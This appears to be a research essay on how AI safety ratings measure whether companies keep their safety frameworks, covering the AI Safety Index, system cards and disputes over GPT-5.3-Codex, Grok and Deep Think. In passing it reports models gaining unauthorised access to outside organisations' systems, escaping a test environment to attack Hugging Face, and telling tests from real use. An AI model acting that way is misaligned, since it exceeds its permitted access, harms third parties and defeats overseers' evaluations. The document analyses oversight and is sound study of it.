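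However, it is hard to say how much the record lowered Meta's published grade, because the grade also covers corporate structure and each panellist decided how to weigh the parts. Publishing separate scores for policy and record, even rough ones, would let readers see the gap the institute found between them.

A company's public record also depends on how much outside scrutiny it gets. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published whistleblowing policy and no reported cases of retaliation. Some reviewers concluded there was little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reported failures. Large American companies attract journalists and lawsuits, so reviewers are more likely to learn of their bad behaviour. A company whose staff have no safe way to speak up may well have a cleaner public record than one whose staff do.

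### Benchmarks and incidents

The Current Harms domain contains all the outside measurement. The staff used two benchmarks from Stanford, the TrustLLM benchmark from a large group of research institutions, and a set of benchmarks compiled by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. These test the models themselves, so a company can't improve its results by redrafting a policy. Alibaba Cloud, which has no published framework, had the highest average on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, 0.98 out of 1, ahead of OpenAI (0.97) and Anthropic (0.96).

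That result doesn't mean Alibaba Cloud manages severe risks better than Anthropic. HELM Safety mostly tests whether a model refuses violent, fraudulent or discriminatory requests and resists attempts to change its answer. A model could do well even if its developer had set no risk thresholds or ignored every threshold in its framework. Reviewers said that passing such tests amounts to clearing "basic functionality". The benchmarks are good evidence of a model's everyday behaviour but weak evidence of whether its developer follows its framework.

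The published scores also need checking. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.00 on the social discrimination test, one of the five HELM Safety tests. Its published average of 0.87 is correct only if that test is left out. Including it lowers the average to 0.70, close to last-placed Mistral's 0.67. Claude scores 0.99 on the same test, so Gemini's zero looks more like a failed run than a real result, but the grading sheet doesn't explain it. The sheets also sometimes combine evidence from different models, as when they use the Grok 4.1 model card to cover xAI's testing but give benchmark results for Grok 4.3.

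All four benchmark sheets mark Meta's Muse Spark model as "Not available". Meta's D- in Current Harms therefore rests on the other evidence, such as a $375 million jury finding over children's safety that one reviewer cited.

The institute added two indicators to this domain in 2026, on safety incidents and on military use, and both give conduct more weight. The incident record counted heavily against xAI, after reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of minors. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military use, yet reviewers explicitly counted it only against Anthropic, whose Pentagon work they called "questionable". Letting experts weigh the evidence freely allows good judgement, but the same conduct can then lower one company's rating more than another's.

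### Credit for promises, and trust in reports

In some places, however, the index gives credit for signatures or unverified claims. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have published no safety framework, yet the Future of Life Institute says they received some credit in that domain for signing relevant commitments. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". The effect was small, since DeepSeek and Mistral still failed, and the D- grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also reflect their dedicated safety teams. But a D- in one domain adds at least 0.12 points to the overall score, about an eighth of Z.ai's total.

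Information Sharing has a group of five indicators on voluntary cooperation, including whether a company has signed the EU Code of Practice. Signing the Code commits a company to more than endorsing a public statement does, because it creates duties to a regulator. Raters still observe only the signature, not whether the company complies. The Seoul indicator is the exception in principle, because the institute defines it as adherence to the promise to develop a framework.

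A legal duty can stand in for evidence in the same way. On watermarking, the grading sheet has a "Yes" for the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, because a national standard requires labels on AI-generated content. The staff note that the Chinese government enforces the rule, which makes compliance more likely, but the "Yes" is still an inference from the legal requirement to what the companies do.

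Because the institute assumes that official reports are truthful, its panellists rely on Meta's own account of Muse Spark's safety. Meta concluded that, without safeguards, the model met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats, and that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Panellists can judge whether the report describes sensible tests, but they can't see Meta's data or test the safeguards against a determined attacker themselves.

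The institute says it has trouble distinguishing a company that discloses little from one that does little. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their model weights from theft, so the institute instead looks at how they assess the cyberattack risks of their models. But a company could test thoroughly whether its model helps hackers and still guard the model itself poorly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

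### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of safety practices, rated Google DeepMind far above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues, who assessed only the companies' written frameworks, rated Meta one point above Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute also rates Google DeepMind higher, at 2.01 points to Meta's 1.32.

Most of the difference comes from the evidence each rater used. In the index, Google DeepMind's biggest leads over Meta are in information sharing (B- versus D+), current harms (C versus D-), risk assessment (C+ versus D+) and existential safety (D versus F). Its lead on frameworks is small (C versus C-). If the institute rounds scores down, the framework domain accounts for at most about 0.1 of the 0.69-point gap.

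But the reversal also appears within the framework domain, where breadth of evidence doesn't explain it. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's four headings there and relied on evidence SaferAI supplied, but its own panel did the scoring. Like Stelling and colleagues, the panel thought well of Meta's risk modelling, which it called "strong threat modeling", but it marked Meta down for weak coverage of chemical and biological risks and for giving its board no power over deployment. The panel credited Google DeepMind for tying its security measures to levels drawn up by RAND, a research organisation, but marked it down for having no audit and no clear decision-maker.

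A change in weighting may be enough to reverse the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. In SaferAI's scores, Google DeepMind leads Meta on risk treatment, 27% to 20%, but trails on the other three dimensions. Risk treatment counts for a quarter of the total. If it counted for more than about 34%, and the other three shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would rank higher; at 40%, it would lead by 21.6% to 21.0%. A panellist who believes that safeguards matter more than well-defined risk tolerances could therefore reach the institute's ranking from SaferAI's scores.

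In the meantime, Google DeepMind also extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta published a fuller version of its own. Stelling and colleagues therefore scored older texts than those covered by the institute's June 2026 evidence, and a one-point difference in 2025 is weak support for any ranking.

The agreement between the two broader raters is not independent confirmation, because the institute takes its list of companies' technical safety research partly from AI Lab Watch, adding later work and companies that Stein-Perlman did not cover. Google DeepMind's long record of published research therefore counts in its favour in both ratings. That research is real and public, but it shows what the company has studied, not whether it followed its framework when it released a particular model.

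## What outsiders can observe of a company's practice

An outsider needs some public trace of what a company did to find out whether it followed its framework when it released a particular model. If a company promises to publish a system card with each release, anyone can check whether it did by comparing the dates. But a company that promises to restrict which employees may copy a model's weights could break that promise for years without anyone outside noticing.

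### Which promises leave a public trace

The table below sorts seven commitments by how much outsiders can check. Four come from safety frameworks, as summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from over 100 experts. The other three are among the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

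| Visibility | Commitment | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | White House signatories: report each model's capabilities, limits and safety tests | Whether a report exists, its date and what it covers | Tests the company left out |
| Checkable | xAI: set risk thresholds as scores on public benchmarks | The score, by running the same benchmark on the released model | Scores of unreleased versions |
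| Partly checkable | Google DeepMind: run early-warning tests with set alert thresholds | The tests and scores the company reports | How hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and often the score that would raise an alarm |
| Partly checkable | White House signatories: use independent experts to red-team major releases | The names of some testers and a summary of their work | Their access, pay and freedom to publish |
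| Hidden | White House signatories: limit access to model weights to staff who need it | Whatever the company says about its security | Who has access |
| Hidden | OpenAI: halt development of a model at its Critical level until safeguards meet the required standard | Whatever OpenAI announces about unreleased models | What staff do with a model before release |
| Hidden | NVIDIA: have an independent committee approve the risk assessment for its riskiest models | That the rule exists | The assessment, the vote and any pressure on the committee |

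A promise that is easy to check may still do little to constrain the company. Outsiders can compare Grok's benchmark scores with xAI's thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach to a release decision and calls the thresholds effectively non-binding.

Outside testing is less transparent than it looks. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing evaluation reports, found that most omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had to the model. A month's work by specialists with full access could therefore look much the same in a system card as a few days' work through an ordinary chat window.

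The commitments outsiders can't observe include some of the most important ones, such as securing model weights, since a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. Outsiders often can't work out who makes the decisions either. The institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. If outsiders don't know which body has that power, they can't report that executives have overruled it.

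### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest attempt to check companies' promises one by one. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they scored all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments, which predate most safety frameworks. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

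The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage in the text, which made 480 marks across the sixteen companies. They counted only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers, model cards and policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly for fairness, since companies then "control their scores by deciding what information to publish". The study is therefore also a document-based rating, although it grades companies' accounts of what they did and not only their promises.

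Two researchers separately marked every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The team settled the rest by discussion. SaferAI's seven-point scale requires finer judgements than a yes or no, so two people applying it separately might well disagree more often.

The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each got 67%. These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical reports on meeting such commitments. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

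The commitments' average scores varied about as widely as the companies' scores. Wang and colleagues did not sort the commitments by visibility, so the last column is inferred from what each commitment requires.

| Commitment | Average score | Could outsiders normally see a company keeping it? |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of AI-generated content | 92% | Mostly, by inspecting the content |
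| Public reporting | 64% | Yes, because publishing is the promise |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Partly: papers are public, the authority of safety teams is not |
| Information sharing | 53% | Partly: memberships are public, the information shared is not |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Partly, depending on what companies report |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Mostly, through public programmes |
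| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Yes, because a reward scheme has to be advertised |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Hardly at all |

Scores could also vary within a single commitment, depending on what outsiders could see. On information sharing, all sixteen companies got the mark for joining a suitable forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the mark for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the institute access to their models.

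### What a zero means

A company got a 1 if the researchers found published documents showing that it had done what the indicator described. It got a 0 if the documents didn't show this or if there were none. About 224 of the 480 marks were zeros. The scores don't distinguish inadequate documents from missing ones, but readers can, because the researchers published a justification for each mark.

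Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues defend scoring companies on public evidence because the companies made these promises publicly and say they support transparency. That is a reasonable way to score accountability to the public. But in the abstract they describe the low marks for weight security as "systemically poor performance" on that commitment, which overstates the evidence.

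A company's silence is stronger evidence that a practice is missing when outsiders would normally see the practice. The eight companies that scored zero for a reward scheme probably had none that covered AI systems, because a scheme can't attract reports if no outsider has heard of it. The zeros for weight security are much weaker evidence. A company may protect its weights well and prefer not to describe how, and the researchers acknowledge that full openness could undermine security. They also point out that every security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably say more than they do.

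The study was also inconsistent in how it scored commitments that didn't apply to a company. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was about 84%, which was still the highest for any commitment. But companies that largely don't develop models got zeros on weight security. The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% and 22.9%, and the whole difference comes from whether Palantir, a data analytics company, is scored at 0% or 100%.

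These qualifications tend to disappear when others cite the results. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite a study, apparently this one, as finding that companies showed "the highest commitment" to measures such as watermarking and the lowest to securing weights. The study shows only that most of the companies had published little about security, but a policymaker reading the update would reasonably conclude that AI companies neglect it, which may also be true.

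Companies have lost points for practices their policies don't mention since at least autumn 2023. That autumn, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared six companies' policies with 42 practices recommended by the British government. Amazon lost points because its policy didn't mention model cards. Anthropic came first with 82%, and lost points mainly on controlling and auditing its training data. The reviewers thought the company had misread the government's request as being about users' data, and so had not described how it handled training data.

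Wang and colleagues assessed companies' claims rather than simply accepting them. Salesforce said that its reward scheme for reporting security flaws met the commitment, but the researchers gave it no mark because it hadn't said that the scheme covered its AI systems. They were more generous on vague commitments, giving credit for any constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

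### What system cards prove

System cards are the most detailed public evidence of what a company did before it released a model. Outsiders can use them to partly check some commitments, such as a promise to test for dangerous abilities. But a card can report many test results without showing that the model is safe.

In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Stein-Perlman argued that a company claiming its tests show a model isn't dangerous should explain which results would have shown the opposite. It should also give some reason to think the tests brought out everything the model can do. He looked at reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that they usually did neither.

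His clearest example is OpenAI's o3 model and the company's High threshold for helping novices create biological threats. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of this threshold, and so had not reached it. As evidence, it reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was nearly too easy to be useful. On the others, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think a model could beat experts on these tests and still not help a novice much, but it didn't give them, and it didn't say what score would have changed its mind. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell from the reported results whether OpenAI had applied its own threshold properly.

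Meta's cybersecurity tests show the other weakness. Meta had concluded from them that a model lacked dangerous abilities. Other researchers repeated some of the tests with more suitable tools and instructions, and on one set the model's success rate rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta was right that the model wasn't dangerous, but that its tests hadn't shown this. The way a company counts attempts can also change a result. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

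Stein-Perlman says he picked the worst examples of elicitation because companies publish too little for anyone to analyse elicitation systematically. He also acknowledges that some of the companies' unexplained choices may be justified. His criticism is therefore about what the reports demonstrate, and doesn't establish that the companies broke their frameworks or released dangerous models.

Since he wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, as Bengio and colleagues noted in their November 2025 update. That answers part of the complaint, since a company that treats a model as dangerous no longer has to prove that it isn't. But outsiders then need to know how well the safeguards work, which may be even harder to judge from a system card than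 a model's test scores are.

Reporting has not clearly improved. In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and still asked developers for more transparency in the areas where they report little. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), transparency about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build products on, fell in 2025 after rising the year before. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, argues in a post that alignment assessments, which test whether a model might pursue aims its developers didn't intend, are less reliable than system cards suggest, partly because models can probably tell when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues say in their 2026 report that models now distinguish tests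 from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. If so, companies know less about their own models than their reports imply, and a more candid system card would not fix that.

### How much a partial record can establish

Suppose a company has made 40 commitments. Outsiders can check 12 of them and find that the company has kept 9. (These numbers are invented.) It has kept 9 ÷ 12 = 75% of the commitments anyone can check. But it could have broken all of the 28 hidden ones, or kept them all, so the true share lies somewhere between

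9 ÷ 40 = 22.5% and (9 + 28) ÷ 40 = 92.5%.

The range is 70 percentage points wide because outsiders can't see 28 of the 40 commitments, and it would be just as wide however well the company did on the other 12. A rival that kept all 12 of its visible commitments, out of 40, could have kept anywhere from 30% to 100% of the total. That overlaps with most of the first company's range, so outsiders can't tell from the public record whether the rival keeps more of its promises.

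The company's overall record is 75% only if it keeps hidden commitments as often as visible ones. It probably keeps them less often, because other people are less likely to notice when it breaks them. If it kept only half of its hidden commitments, its true share would be (9 + 14) ÷ 40 = 57.5%. It may keep some hidden commitments more often, however. For example, it has strong commercial reasons to stop competitors from stealing its weights, whether or not anybody is checking. Narrowing the range would require the company to publish more or somebody with access to its internal records to check them.

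Nobody appears to have published this calculation for a real safety framework. Bengio and colleagues say that outside assessments of compliance with frameworks "remain limited" because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and there are no standardised external audits. They also list how far companies meet their voluntary commitments as a gap in the evidence. They suggest that adherence probably varies between companies and subjects, but they base this on a study of earlier voluntary commitments, apparently the one on the White House commitments. If so, their evidence is mostly about disclosure.

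The 2026 report finds that policymakers also have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems. Some companies may not know how well their own measures work. The November 2025 update describes an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on their risk management under a G7 scheme. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

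### Why openness can look like failure

A company that publishes more evidence about its practice gives outsiders more chances to find broken commitments. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two companies have each made 40 commitments. The first breaks 4 and publishes enough for outsiders to check 30. If breaches are equally common among the visible and hidden commitments, outsiders will find 3. The second breaks 16 but publishes enough to check only 5, so outsiders will find 2. The first company therefore has more confirmed breaches, even though it broke a quarter as many commitments.

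Dividing the number of breaches by the number of commitments checked gives a better comparison, 10% against 40%. But the 40% figure is based on five commitments, and the company decides what to publish. If it released evidence only on the commitments it has kept, outsiders would find no breaches.

Ratings that count confirmed breaches tend to favour secretive companies. The White House study scores a company zero when it finds no public evidence that a promise was kept, and this method favours companies that publish a lot about themselves. Publishing evidence of a kept promise can only raise a company's score, and publishing evidence of a broken one does not lower it.

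The Future of Life Institute's index contains a small example of a company being criticized for something it disclosed. OpenAI admitted in the survey that the outside tests of GPT-5.5 had finished late, and the institute advises it to assess internal risks earlier. The institute gives no such advice to the four companies that did not answer the survey, though they may well do the same thing or worse.

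### Evidence that arrives after the grade

Even a company that discloses its failures may do so too late for a rating to take them into account. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) revealed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The earliest incidents were in April. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its panel gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of the nine companies without knowing about the incidents. The panel had assessed Anthropic's testing on Claude Opus 4.7, one of the three models involved.

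The panel could not have learned of the three incidents by asking Anthropic, which didn't know about them either. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. The institute publishes its index twice a year, and the last winter edition came out in December. If the next winter edition does too, the incidents will first count towards Anthropic's grade about eight months after the earliest of them.

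## Cases where conduct departed from the text, and whether ratings showed it

Incidents like Anthropic's show that a company's controls failed, but not that it broke a promise. Showing a breach requires comparing a clause of the framework with what the company did. Outsiders have had enough public evidence to try this in four disputes since mid-2025. The Midas Project has pressed three of them, and because it campaigns against broken promises, it reads clauses more as an advocate than as a neutral party. In a fifth case, Anthropic rewrote its pause pledge.

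### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table of the safeguards the company requires when a model reaches each threshold. For a model at the High threshold in cybersecurity, these include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, meaning wide use by OpenAI's staff. Such safeguards should catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against them.

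On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a launch as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but could not rule it out, because the model had passed all three of its cybersecurity tests. In one test, which involved breaking into simulated networks, the model succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

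OpenAI announced at the top of the card that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Further down, it described its monitoring of how staff used its coding models, which had run for five months but was asynchronous, so it did not stop harmful actions as they happened. OpenAI conceded that the monitoring did not protect against harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which the company argues that its safeguards are sufficient. That comes close to admitting that the misalignment safeguards were below standard, so the dispute is mostly about whether OpenAI needed them.

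OpenAI replied, in a note in the same card, that it had recently realised its framework was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. This is the ability to carry out a long chain of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. A spokesperson told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

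Both readings have some support in the framework. In the cybersecurity entry, the words "in conjunction with" appear in the column describing the risk, not the column listing the safeguards. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a safeguard should be read alongside the risk it addresses, and the only misalignment risk described there involves long-range autonomy. But a separate rule under long-range autonomy calls for a safeguards report on misalignment when a model is High in any category. If the cybersecurity clause also applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would largely repeat that rule. The critics' reading is more natural because nothing in the safeguards column makes the requirement conditional.

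Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group: "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong from April 2025, gave the same interpretation as the critics ten months before the dispute, but with some doubt. It listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added "probably". This earlier reading is useful because nobody yet had a stake in the answer.

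The evidence on autonomy is mixed too. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked the ability, since a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and American government testers saw the model make new findings after tens of hours. But Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported near-perfect scores when it instructed the model to sabotage other models in short, simulated tasks. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model can't do, and OpenAI's reply relied partly on such an argument.

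The Midas Project alleged that the release violated SB 53. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) then reported that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for internal use.

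California did eventually act, but over the attack. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced the subpoena at the end of September, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the state sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The caption cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major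 AI lab has identified.

No public SB 53 action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The July attack resembles the danger OpenAI described in its cybersecurity entry, which mentions models that could bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services". But the attack involved experimental models, so it cannot establish whether OpenAI broke the clause in February.

### xAI's 50% limit and Grok 4

xAI made a much more precise promise. In Gallagher's account of its August 2025 framework, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts as an agent.

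xAI would have a good defence if it had written an exception for coding models into the framework. Gallagher mentions none, and she describes the case as one of ignoring the rules. These remain her organisation's allegations, but the disagreement is narrow. Neither side disputes the score or the limit, only which models the limit covers.

xAI has faced no obvious consequence, and SB 53 did not take effect until the following January. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but 49% can only be below the limit if it is the rate of lying.) One point is a slim margin. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model whose true rate was 50% would often score 49% or 51% by chance, since the standard error is

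√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

xAI may therefore have met its limit on the measured score with a model that was no more honest than the limit allowed.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. The company's framework, which promised to share evaluation results, was still the February draft at the time. Gallagher says that draft consisted largely of placeholders, so xAI could have argued that it was unfinished. But confirming that a model card is missing requires no interpretation. xAI did publish a card for the later Grok 4.1.

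### Google's Deep Think update

Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gallagher, again the source for this case, compares that score with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, so the difference doesn't show how much the update improved Deep Think.

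The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro since the update, and that the public had used a frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

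Her inference is plausible, but in the words she quotes, Google's promise depends on what the system can do, not on which model it uses. A large enough rise in performance would trigger a new evaluation even if Google had only given the old model more time to think. If Google ran the additional tests before launch, it may have kept its promise without showing anyone, because in the quoted words it promised to evaluate the update but set no deadline for publishing the results. Outsiders can't tell whether Google kept its promise, even from the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

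### Anthropic's pause pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

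No breach occurred, because Anthropic changed the promise before it had to keep it. The change probably carried little legal risk, since Anthropic had published a separate document to comply with SB 53. The Future of Life Institute has asked Anthropic to reverse the change, and its reviewers describe the retreat by several leading companies as a "moving goalpost". Checking whether Anthropic follows its framework would not detect this problem, because the same conduct looks more compliant when measured against a looser text.

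According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said one reason for the change was that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a company can comply with a strict pause rule by concluding that its model falls just short of the threshold, and outsiders are badly placed to check that conclusion. A strict rule can therefore move the problem from the public wording to the company's internal testing.

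### What precise wording makes provable

The four disputes can be arranged by how much argument is left once both sides accept the public facts.

| Case | The company's promise | What outsiders could see | What remains to argue about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Share evaluation results | No model card at release | Whether a draft framework counts |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Don't deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK | A score of 71.9% | Whether the limit covers coding models |
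| GPT-5.3-Codex | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use at High cyber capability | OpenAI's statement that its monitoring was not adequate | Whether the requirement depends on long-range autonomy |
| Deep Think | New evaluations after a "material increase in performance" | A large jump on a public benchmark | Which model it was, what Google tested and when |

xAI's numerical limit leaves it with one excuse, and a weak one. Google's "material" leaves far more room, even though a score of 84.6% against 31.1% would strike most people as material. In OpenAI's case, a single added phrase, such as "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy", would have resolved the main disagreement. This is the best argument for grading text. A rater that penalises vague triggers and missing conditions is penalising the features that let a company deny a breach later.

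The argument assumes that raters can spot the ambiguity in advance, and OpenAI's framework gives reason for doubt. Stelling and colleagues ranked that framework second among twelve, with 33%. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions the same text requires and which it only allows, and reached the harsher conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. If they are right, OpenAI could hardly have broken the framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, because the framework had committed it to nothing. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since 33% is a low score and second place only means that most of the others scored lower. But a reader who relied on the ranking would have expected OpenAI's wording to be among the firmest, and it didn't even make clear whether a listed safeguard was mandatory.

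Precise wording also doesn't create consequences by itself. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model ships. As a result, each company was the first to judge its own clause and decided in its own favour. OpenAI also promised to make its preferred meaning explicit in future versions. A text-only rating might reward the clearer clause, even though the safeguard would apply to fewer models.

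### Whether the grades moved

These cases should have lowered any rating that measured adherence. The AI Safety Index gives a rough test, because three of the cases occurred between its December 2025 edition and the June 2026 cut-off for the next.

| Company | Case | Overall grade, Winter 2025 | Overall grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dropped the pause pledge, February 2026 | C+ | C+ |
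| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Deep Think, February 2026 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1, July and August 2025 | D | F |

OpenAI's lower grade looks like a response to the dispute, but the drop may be tiny, since its score missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. xAI's cases came before the winter edition, and its later drop to an F was at least partly due to the reports of sexual images made with Grok.

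The Safety Frameworks grades should be the most relevant, but they are harder to reconcile with the companies' conduct. Between the Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, xAI's grade fell from D+ to D and Anthropic's rose from C to B-. xAI's grade moved in the direction its conduct would suggest, but its conduct may not be the cause. The earlier edition came out in July 2025, before xAI replaced its draft, so xAI published a fuller framework and got a lower grade, which is evidence that more text doesn't always earn more credit. The institute's main complaint about xAI's framework is the missing link between thresholds and release decisions, which a reviewer could notice from the document alone, without knowing about Grok Code Fast 1. If the institute rounds down, the fall from D+ to D could also be anything from almost nothing to nearly 0.7 points.

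Anthropic's rise is the more awkward result, because the company dropped its strongest commitment during the same period. On the same assumption, the rise was between 0.4 and 1.0 points, too large for rounding to explain. The grade went up even though reviewers had noticed the change and the first recommendation to Anthropic in the institute's report was to undo it.

Three other explanations for the rise are possible, and the published record doesn't let anyone choose between them.

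- Anthropic may have improved the rest of its framework. The institute praises it as comparatively detailed and credits its commitments to third-party audits. Some of the versions that followed 3.0 may have added provisions the panel valued more than the pledge.
- The panel's membership changed between editions. With seven reviewers, replacing one who would give a D with one who would give a B+ raises the average by (3.3 − 1.0) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.33 points, a full step on the letter scale. If only some of the seven graded frameworks, one person matters more.
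- Averaging may have hidden the loss. A pause pledge is one provision among dozens in a framework.

Averaging across SaferAI's criteria can hide the loss of an important commitment. If Anthropic lost its entire 50% mark on the criterion for stopping development, its overall score would fall by about 0.8 points at the average criterion weight, from 34% to 33%. Most critics regard the pledge to stop as the core of the policy, but a 65-item checklist can reflect that only if its makers give the item much more weight. The Future of Life Institute's panellists were free to treat the loss as decisive. Apparently they did not, or other improvements outweighed it.

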